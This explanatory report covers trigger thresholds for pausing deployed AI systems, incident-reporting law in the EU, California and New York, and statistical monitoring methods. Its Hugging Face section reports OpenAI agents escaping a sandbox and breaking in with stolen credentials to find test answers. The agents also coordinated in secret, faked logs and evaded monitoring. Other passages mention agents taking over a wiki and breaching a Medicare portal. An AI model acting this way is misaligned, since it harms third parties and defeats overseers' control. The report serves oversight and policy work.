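# Trigger Thresholds for Pausing or Changing Deployed AI Systems: Statistical Anomalies and Reported Harm

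## What a trigger threshold is and what the dispute is about

A trigger threshold is a level, set in advance, at which a measurement or a count of harm reports requires a specified review or action for an AI system already in use. The system's operator, meaning the company that runs it whether or not it built the underlying model, tracks these figures. Drug regulators and stock exchanges have used similar rules for decades. In AI they are still mostly proposals, and people who agree that companies should monitor their systems after release disagree about how much the decision to act should depend on a number.

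A chatbot with 10 million weekly users might, in a normal week, have 7,000 users (0.07%) whose conversations the operator's software flags for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Under one possible trigger threshold, if the share exceeds 0.10% in any calendar week, the operator must notify the regulator within three days and begin reviewing every recent change to the model. This rule is hypothetical, but the 0.07% is based on a real estimate. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show such signs in a given week.

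The rule has six parts: a measurement (the share of weekly users whose conversations the software flags), a baseline, or the normal rate used to judge changes (0.07%), a level (0.10%), a time window (one week), a recipient (the regulator) and a consequence (the review). A poor choice of any one part can make the rule fail. Suppose a faulty update pushes the share to 0.12% for three weeks before the operator fixes it. With a weekly window, the share crosses the level in the first week and triggers a review. With a thirteen-week window, the share averages about 0.08%, which is too low to trigger one.

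The baseline is uncertain. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can shift its figures significantly, and that its estimates may change as it refines its definitions and as its users change. A company that redefines "possible signs" therefore moves its own baseline, even if unintentionally. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that operators recalibrate their thresholds on a regular schedule and after every major change to a system, and that they log each recalibration decision.

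Some organisations monitor their systems but have not yet decided what to do when they detect an anomaly, so they have no trigger threshold. A participant in workshops on monitoring held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2025 complained that nobody knew what the plan was once someone had detected an anomaly (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

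Crossing the threshold proves little by itself, but it is a signal, meaning a pattern strong enough to deserve investigation. The flagged share describes the users, and it could rise because of a frightening news event or because a new group of people started using the chatbot. OpenAI also estimates how often its model's replies fall short of the company's own standard for such conversations, and a threshold on that figure would measure the system's behavior more directly.

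### Thresholds before release and after it

The best-known thresholds in AI policy apply before a system reaches the public. At a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out the levels at which severe risks would become intolerable. Shortly afterwards, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorted pre-release thresholds by what they measure. A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model; the EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers who use more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do in tests, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. A risk threshold is based on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

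Koessler and colleagues gave each kind of threshold a different role. Training compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger, so regulators should use it as an initial filter. Capabilities track danger better, and crossing a capability threshold should be the main trigger for extra safety measures. Risk is what society cares about, but estimates of AI risk are so unreliable that risk thresholds should inform decisions without determining them. They argue for setting a limit in advance because companies have strong incentives to find any risk acceptable in hindsight. They also concede that a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce a low estimate.

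OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows that crossing a capability threshold can change the conditions of a release without preventing it. In August 2026, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the level it calls critical in its Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy. It paused only those activities involving Astra that failed its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it can find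 unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, the company released it with the strengthened protections outlined in *Safety overview* (2026).

A trigger threshold on a deployed system concerns what the system has done, or what has happened to people who use it or are affected by its decisions, whereas a capability threshold concerns what a model could do. This difference weakens the main objection raised by Koessler and colleagues, who distrusted risk estimates largely because analysts had little data from past incidents and had to rely on modelling and expert judgement. An operator with millions of users has plenty of data, at least on harms common enough to count. This advantage disappears for rare catastrophes, because a rule based on past cases would take effect only after a catastrophe had happened.

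Testing before release cannot replace such rules either. Rao and colleagues point out that developers mostly run these tests in controlled settings, that the same input can produce different outputs, and that some models have detected when they were being tested.

### Who holds the evidence

A threshold on a deployed system can use two kinds of evidence: anomaly measures and harm reports. An anomaly measure is a number computed from the system's own operation that shows how far its behaviour departs from normal. Examples include the flagged share in the chatbot case and the rate at which staff override a system's recommendations. The operator holds the logs used to compute these numbers, and outsiders can seldom check them. A harm report is an account of harm from someone outside the company, such as a user, an affected person, a community group, or a doctor or other professional. Some harm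 reports reach the operator as bug reports, while others go to the police, journalists or public databases of AI incidents. These databases differ in how they define an incident, and their definitions also differ from those in law.

No single party sees everything, including the operator. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases. Those were faults in cloud services, so the proportion for injuries to people could be quite different. Sidhu and colleagues also argue that when harms are spread thinly over many people, operators may have nothing to detect, and discovery then depends entirely on reports from those affected.

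Reports also miss some harms. A job applicant who never learns that software ranked her last will not complain about it, though the operator's logs may show the pattern. Participants in the NIST workshops said that incident tracking depends heavily on news coverage.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when a measurement crosses a threshold but nothing is wrong, and a miss occurs when a real fault causes no crossing. Lowering the threshold for a given measurement reduces misses but increases false alarms.

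Suppose the chatbot's flagged share varies from week to week around an average of 0.07%, with a standard deviation (the typical size of a swing) of 0.01 percentage points. Suppose also that the swings follow a bell curve and that each week is independent of the last. A threshold of 0.10% is then three standard deviations above the baseline, and the share crosses it by chance about once in 740 weeks, or fourteen years. If a faulty update raises the true average to 0.09%, the share has only a 16% chance of passing 0.10% in any one week, so the fault runs for about six weeks, on average, before anyone must act. Lowering the threshold to 0.09% cuts the average wait to two weeks but raises the rate of false alarms to about one every 44 weeks. A large operator may watch many measurements, and two hundred thresholds set this way would produce four or five false alarms a week. Sidhu and colleagues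 warn that staff who face a stream of alerts grow tired of them.

Better measurement reduces the trade-off between false alarms and missed faults. If the operator could halve the weekly swings, a threshold of 0.085% would again give one false alarm in fourteen years and would still catch the same fault in 84% of weeks.

Rare events are harder to measure, however. OpenAI compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Among a million people, a test that catches 99% of the sick and wrongly flags 1% of the healthy would find 99 of the 100 who are ill but also flag 9,999 who are well. The chatbot's operator has the same problem with individual conversations, and false flags also affect the measured share of users. If a revision of the detection software wrongly flags an extra 0.04% of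 users, that share rises from 0.07% to 0.11% and crosses the threshold, although nothing about the users or the chatbot has changed.

Where to set the threshold therefore depends partly on the consequences of each type of error. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends choosing a monitoring test with the consequences of false alarms and delayed detection in mind, and Sidhu and colleagues want operators to write down how many errors of each type they will tolerate. The operator bears the consequences of most false alarms, while the people the system harms bear the consequences of misses, and statistics cannot settle whose losses should weigh more.

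### Review or pause

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the threshold triggers. A needless review takes some staff time, but a needless pause takes the service away from everyone who relies on it, which may include people in distress who find the chatbot useful. Many people therefore accept thresholds that start a review but reject thresholds that force a pause. Some rules already combine automatic action with human judgment. In the Australian government's AI standard, *Statement 36* calls for an automatic return to the last stable version after critical failures defined in advance, and for a person to analyse any other failure and decide what to do.

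*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published in August 2025, shows a similar split among experts. The researchers invited 379 people from the OECD's network of AI experts and from the research community outside it, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), though many skipped some. Another 45 people answered a separate public consultation.

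The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (an average of 1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how they are set (1.54). They disagreed that AI companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43) and, more mildly, that governments alone should (−0.42). If a system exceeds a risk threshold, they wanted the company to scrutinise it further before deployment (1.49). The average was 0.00 for a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above the threshold. That statement was not among the five with the widest spread of answers, which suggests weak opinions more than a sharp split. The experts were divided over using capability thresholds to decide whether to pause development, which had the second-widest spread of all the statements.

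Experts were more willing to accept a shutdown when the threshold was a red line, which the survey defined as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of safeguards.

| Average agreement with each response | Capability threshold | Red line |
|---|---|---|
| Notify an independent public body | 1.16 | 1.35 |
| Pause development and deployment | 0.83 (if adequate safeguards are lacking) | 1.27 |
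| Use the threshold to decide on rolling back or shutting down a deployed system | 0.71 | 1.07 |

The sectors differed even on whether to notify an independent public body when a capability threshold is crossed, which respondents from private companies rated only 0.5 and everyone else rated 1.33. The survey dealt mainly with compute, capability and estimated risk, so its results apply to counts of harm reports only by analogy. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds are appropriate, and that the questionnaire may have implied that they are.

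### The main positions

Supporters of binding triggers want companies to be required to make a deployment correction whenever a threshold is crossed. A deployment correction is any restriction on a system already in use, from blocking some users to full withdrawal. Supporters expect a company under commercial pressure to find reasons to carry on if it is allowed to decide after the threshold is crossed, and they point out that harm continues while it deliberates. They accept that some pauses will be unnecessary.

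Others think crossing a threshold should trigger an investigation and a duty to notify, with the remedy left to whoever examines the case. Koessler and colleagues take this position on risk thresholds. They suggest that crossing one might oblige a company to run further tests with outside evaluators, or to inform its board or regulator, which could hold a veto. They would give the thresholds more weight as risk estimates improve.

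Advocates of expert discretion would not set fixed trigger levels. Engineers, clinicians and regulators would instead weigh the evidence as it came in and judge each case in context, because an error rate that is harmless in a film recommender may be intolerable in a hospital. Advocates of discretion also cite Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people make it a target. Some participants in the Oxford study came close to this view. They questioned whether thresholds are a suitable tool for governing advanced AI, given how hard it is to measure the relevant quantities.

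## Defining the events that count

Anyone who sets a threshold on incidents must first decide what an incident is. Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have mostly chosen events that have already caused serious harm. Such an event triggers a report to a public body but does not by itself oblige anyone to pause or change the system.

### What current law covers

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

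- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) pointed out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that businesses have complained about the resulting confusion.

Two separate duties rely on this definition. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure. Sidhu and colleagues give its time limits as two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days for a death and fifteen days for anything else. The European Commission expected the article to apply from August 2026, but in July 2026 the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others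 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). Article 73 therefore seems to apply to almost nobody yet.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which now applies, covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing systemic risk. They must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission's regulator for such models, "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The reports go to regulators, not to the public. The deadlines come from the general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. It allows five days after the company becomes aware of a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI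 confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Fortune (2026) reported a two-day limit for the most severe incidents.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
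2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the scale at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

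Only the fourth kind can occur without injury or damage. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Mayer Brown, 2025).

New York's RAISE Act at first set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but legislators amended it to adopt California's definition. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, both take effect at the start of 2027 with a 72-hour reporting limit. All three state laws bind the developers of frontier models, so a hospital that runs a chatbot built on another company's model doesn't have to report anything under them.

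### Graded levels and single cases

Financial firms in the EU report computer failures under a more finely graded rule, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists its thresholds as more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, more than 24 hours' duration, two or more member states affected, or a financial impact above €100,000. A bank can check each of these against its own records within hours. A chatbot company can't measure "serious harm to a person's health" this way, because it seldom learns what happened to a user after a conversation ended.

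But DORA's thresholds would not transfer easily to AI, because they suit outages, which affect a large share of customers at once. In the hypothetical chatbot, the faulty update would add 5,000 people in possible crisis each week, and the total of 12,000 would still be far below DORA's threshold of 100,000. An AI rule with the same structure would need lower thresholds for more serious harms.

The World Health Organization's International Health Regulations require governments to notify the organisation of even one case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza strain that spreads between people. Smallpox no longer circulates, so its baseline is zero and a single case is an anomaly.

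### Ten incidents, eight criteria

Gomez and colleagues drew on both precedents to build a procedure for judging AI incidents. It decides whether an incident needs an international response, and it has three possible results: escalate (governments must coordinate), alert (they should share information or offer support) and discard. The assessor works through eight criteria in order:

1. Did an AI system help cause the event, and how confident is the assessor of that?
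2. Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military use, put the event out of scope?
3. Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control of it? Any of these means immediate escalation, whether or not anyone has yet come to harm.
4. Does the event share a root cause with earlier events within a set period? If so, the assessor judges them as a group.
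5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale?
6. Does containing the event require several countries to act?
7. Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident expose a weakness that other systems or countries share?

They then applied the procedure to ten cases. For each case, they asked at which step it would have triggered a response and on what evidence. They also varied the facts to see when the result would change.

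| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up espionage against critical infrastructure | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, on a mass scale | Escalate |
| Researchers entered an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm across several companies' products | Escalate |
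| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, with AI involvement unconfirmed | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to alert authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns with AI-written fake news | Escalate |
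| A pro-Kremlin network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The procedure worked best on sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as the espionage case, which escalated immediately. It worked less well on harm spread across many people. In the Grok and psychological-harm cases, no one could tell whether the harm in any single interaction would have occurred without the AI, and both cases escalated only after the assessors grouped many small events.

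Even then, neither case reached level 4 for any one type of harm. Both scored level 3 on several types at once, and the scale has no way to add them up. Gomez and colleagues nevertheless record both as escalating on severity, which is hard to reconcile with their requirement of level 4. Those two results appear to rest on the assessors' sense that the total harm was severe.

The exercise is more useful for exposing weak points than for measuring accuracy. The same team wrote the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results, and it acknowledges that ten cases are few and that other assessors might decide differently. Every case was notable enough to attract attention, and the team did not test a batch of routine, harmless faults, so the exercise hardly tests for false alarms.

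### Why existing definitions miss incidents

From these cases, Gomez and colleagues identified four design patterns in the AI Act and SB 53 that cause incidents to be missed. One is requiring confirmed harm. A developer may see that someone has stolen a model's weights, or that a model has helped a user with a weapon, but cannot observe the harm that then happens elsewhere. The people who could observe the harm do not know about the theft. By the time anyone connects the two, it may be too late to intervene.

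A second pattern is the use of legal tests that nobody can apply quickly. Before a breach of fundamental rights can act as a trigger, someone has to list the relevant obligations, decide what would infringe each one and find signs of infringement in a developer's data. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* (2026), Gomez and Machado suggest agreeing on measurable proxies before an incident occurs. SB 53's numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm are easy to apply but leave a wide range of lesser harm uncovered. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a cyber breach that causes documented psychological harm among 10,000 users, which would reach neither 50 casualties nor $1 billion in damage.

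Existing frameworks also assume that an incident has a beginning and an end. An ongoing harm, such as the psychological harm that some chatbot users suffer every week, has neither. Treating its mere presence as a trigger would keep the trigger permanently active, but ignoring it would mean the harm never prompts a response. Gomez and colleagues propose setting a tolerance limit and acting on an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. They add that this requires agreed categories of harm, because companies that measure different things cannot compare or pool their figures.

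The remaining pattern is assessing each incident alone. Suppose a transcription tool used in 200 clinics inserts one wrong dose per clinic per month, and staff catch almost all the errors. Each clinic sees an occasional minor slip, but an operator that collects the reports sees 200 a month with the same cause. DORA requires financial firms to combine related failures that share a root cause. SB 53 has no such provision, and its definition of catastrophic harm refers to a single incident.

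*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that the EU's draft guidance on Article 73 has a similar gap because it assumes that one system fails on one occasion. The paper cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without any agreement between sellers. No algorithm had malfunctioned, so a regulator looking for a faulty system would have found none.

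Grouping failures by root cause also needs limits. If "the same root cause" means the same line of faulty code, the rule will fail to group related failures, but if it means that the model sometimes makes false statements, the rule will group almost every error a chatbot makes into one permanent incident. Gomez and colleagues propose three kinds of root cause (technical, capability and contextual), each with its own time window. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures among the field's unsolved problems.

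### A test case: the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet, reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and got in with stolen credentials, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

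The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that about 1,200 AI agents had found a shared message board inside OpenAI's systems, and that 700 of them joined an attack. Under a rule such as "three incidents in a quarter require a review", the attack would require a review if each agent's participation counted as an incident, but not on its own if the whole attack counted as one.

California decided that the hack was not reportable at all. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. Three of the law's four categories clearly did not apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category was deception, which *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) divides into three elements, all of which must be present.

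The first requirement was that the models had deceived OpenAI. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, after the California hearing, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation. According to Mission Local, it found that agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which makes deception much easier to argue.

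The behaviour also had to occur outside a test designed to elicit it. KQED reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking on a set task and had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, because the statute excludes only tests designed to elicit "this behaviour", meaning deception of the developer.

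The last element, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to establish. Arnold and Llerena note that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the potential for harm to some degree, and that this break-in fell far short of mass casualties. California's conclusion may therefore be right even after the August findings. Legislators had set the law's thresholds above anything they had yet seen. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that no frontier company met those thresholds when the law passed.

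### Whether OpenAI had to tell the EU

OpenAI notified the European Commission before disclosing the event publicly. Commission officials described the briefing as voluntary, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required it, both on whether the Act covered the models and on whether the event was serious enough.

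Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this puts the break-in outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI was running an internal test and Article 55 applies to models already on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that OpenAI also maintained that the model chiefly responsible was an internal research model it had never released.

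The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told MLex (2026) that a company's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each case separately. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* went further, saying that the Act applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, but not during testing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that the case-by-case approach gives companies too little legal certainty.

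Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, takes a position between these two. It reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external. On this view, whether the article covers the agents' escape would depend largely on whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model for ordinary work when it happened.

The argument about severity is that the attack fits none of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). It did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and it arguably did not infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines are not binding. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, does set a deadline for reporting such breaches. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians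 and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

No court has settled either point. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both, but a spokesperson said it had so far sent only requests.

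Companies decide for themselves what to report. OpenAI filed an EU report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, although nobody has shown any measurable harm. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* revealed that the company filed none about a later security incident known as RubyGems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, says companies must always report incidents, but she told journalists in November that Brussels had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall picture (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A threshold based on the number of reports would currently depend as much on how companies interpret the law as on how often their systems fail.

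Deadlines also depend on interpretation, because SB 53 counts from discovery and the Code from awareness. OpenAI detected irregular activity by its agents in May, about two months before it announced the break-in. A company that treats an incident as discovered only once its investigation is complete can postpone the deadline for weeks. In a separate case, OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and later apologised for not sharing its preliminary findings sooner.

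### Near misses and first occurrences

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. In one case, researchers got into the exposed Moltbook database and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which a criminal could have used to do far more damage. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accepts near misses, but the AI Act's definition excludes them. Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI framework that requires companies to report them. In aviation, by contrast, international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame.

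Near misses matter most for rare catastrophes, because a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a system has run for 1,000 days without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 0.25% a day, independent from day to day, there would still be about an 8% chance of such a record, so we could not rule out that risk by the usual 95% standard. Yet that daily risk means a 60% chance of catastrophe within a year. Critics of statistical triggers are right that no refinement of the count solves this problem.

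The usual reply is that some events should trigger action the first time they occur, before anyone has confirmed harm, as a single smallpox case does. Gomez and colleagues would reserve this treatment for events where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences. They include weapons assistance, stolen model weights and loss of developer control. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have qualified as loss of control, and it would have been escalated without any inquiry into injuries or costs.

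First-occurrence triggers also have weaknesses. Whether severe harm is "likely" is a risk estimate, and Koessler and colleagues were wary of risk thresholds because such estimates are unreliable. Under the procedure, assessors must also consider AI's causal role before they reach the urgent events. The alleged ricin plot, where nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, was excluded at that step. An assessor who insists on proof there will lose the speed that the trigger is meant to provide. Someone must also notice an event before it can trigger anything. Küsters reports that OpenAI's monitoring system, built to catch such behaviour, missed the agents' coordination, which came to light through an unrelated outage.

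Arnold and Llerena argue more broadly for acting early. Regulators often cannot tell whether an incident involved deception or pointed to a larger danger until they have the details a report is meant to provide, so in their view the law should not require those answers before a report is due. They would have companies report events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or expose failures of safety measures. California's Office of Emergency Services has defended SB 53's narrower approach, telling Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

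The disagreement is easier to resolve for reports than for pauses. State laws require little more than a date and a short summary, so a needless report takes a company almost no effort, and a low bar is reasonable. Pausing a system after a single event requires stronger justification when many people rely on it. A pause before release is much less disruptive. For example, on 20 July, the day before it took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub.

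## Setting thresholds on an operator's own measurements

Chatbots give bad replies to people in crisis every week, so the operator has to set a threshold on the rate of these replies rather than use a first-occurrence trigger. The operator has to choose a measure, a baseline and a trigger level, and decide how to check the figure repeatedly and when a change to the system calls for a new baseline.

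### Choosing the measure

Inputs are the easiest to monitor because nobody has to judge whether the system's answer was right. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, used a model with 48 inputs about each patient to decide which chronically ill people nurses should contact first. In mid-2023 its monitoring software detected a shift in one of these inputs, a blood test called LDH, according to *A global log for medical AI* (2025). But an input can change a lot without affecting the results. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), a large shift in the data caused no meaningful loss of performance, and the researchers concluded that measures based on the model's outputs were more informative.

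Output measures include error rates, refusals and the share of conversations flagged by a classifier (software that sorts text into categories). Some are ambiguous. For example, a rise in refusals may mean a filter has become overcautious, or that more people are asking for help with crimes.

An operator that relies on user ratings could see them improve as a problem grows. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this more often than to conversations in general.

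The rate at which staff override a system has a similar weakness. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) asked eight X-ray readers at two British hospital trusts to accept or reject an AI system's findings in ten sessions over three months. Using a statistical model, they estimated that agreement at one trust rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session. They could not tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the software or had stopped checking it properly.

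An operator needs to record how much people used the system, along with whatever events it counts. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* illustrates this with 479 occasions on which driverless test cars in California left autonomous mode. The four manufacturers ranked differently by total events than by events per mile. For an AI agent, the equivalent of mileage might be hours of work or the number of calls it makes to other software.

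An average can also hide a failure that affects one group. If 5% of a chatbot's users write in Welsh, and the error rate for them triples from 2% to 6%, the overall error rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%. A separate threshold for these users would be more likely to reveal the problem, but it would be based on far fewer cases.

### The baseline and the level

Suppose a classifier normally flags 0.07% of a chatbot's weekly users. An operator with a million weekly users expects 700 flags a week. If chance alone moves the count, its standard deviation is roughly the square root of 700, or 26. A threshold three standard deviations above the baseline is about 779 flags, a rise of 11%. An operator with 10,000 weekly users expects 7 flags, and the same calculation gives a threshold of about 15, more than double the normal number.

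| Weekly users | Expected flags | Threshold | Rise needed to cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7 | 15 | more than 100% |
| 1 million | 700 | 779 | 11% |
| 800 million | 560,000 | 562,200 | 0.4% |

The same rule is therefore stricter for a large operator than for a small one. If a faulty update doubled the rate at the small operator, the count would reach 15 in only 43% of weeks. The small operator would also have more false alarms than a bell curve predicts, about one in 175 weeks instead of one in 740, because such small counts don't follow that curve.

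The last row of the table roughly matches ChatGPT's size in October 2025, when it had about 800 million weekly users according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. A rise of 0.4% at that scale may be real and still not be worth investigating. A better rule would require a rise to be both too large to attribute to chance and large enough to matter, say 20%. The operator with a million users could detect a 20% rise within a week. The operator with 10,000 users would need to combine about 32 weeks of data for a 20% rise to reach three standard deviations. Until then, it would need other evidence, such as harm reports or figures pooled with other companies that use the same model.

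These calculations allow only for chance variation, but news events, holidays and new groups of users also change the count. The earlier example of a chatbot with 10 million users assumed a typical weekly swing of 1,000 flagged users, whereas chance alone would produce a swing of 84. If the underlying rate at the million-user operator varies by 5% from week to week, a threshold of 779 gives a false alarm about every 28 weeks instead of every 740.

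The same problem appears in real data from the driverless cars. For two of the four manufacturers, the variance of monthly counts (the square of the standard deviation) was two to three times what the simple chance model predicts. Waymo's record seemed to show a slight improvement, but the trend was not distinguishable from zero once the analysis allowed for the extra variation. An operator should therefore estimate normal variation from its own past data rather than from the square-root formula.

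Setting a threshold also requires enough past data. A baseline averaged over four weeks is typically off by half a standard deviation. If it is too low by that amount, a threshold three standard deviations above it gives a false alarm every 161 weeks on average, over four times as often as intended.

### Checking the figure every week

A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm carries that risk at every check. If an operator runs the test every week, and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95<sup>52</sup>, or 93%. A threshold of three standard deviations lowers this to about 7%.

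This is the idea behind the control chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. The operator plots each week's figure and investigates any point more than three standard deviations from the baseline. But the chart treats every week separately, so it is slow to reveal a small, lasting change. If the true rate rises by one standard deviation, the chart takes 44 weeks on average to signal.

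A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive weeks. Each week, the operator calculates:

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + z<sub>t</sub> − k)

Each week, the operator adds z<sub>t</sub> − k to a running sum, S, where z<sub>t</sub> is the number of standard deviations by which that week's figure exceeds the baseline. Subtracting the allowance, k, keeps ordinary fluctuations from building up. S starts at zero and cannot fall below it, and an alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

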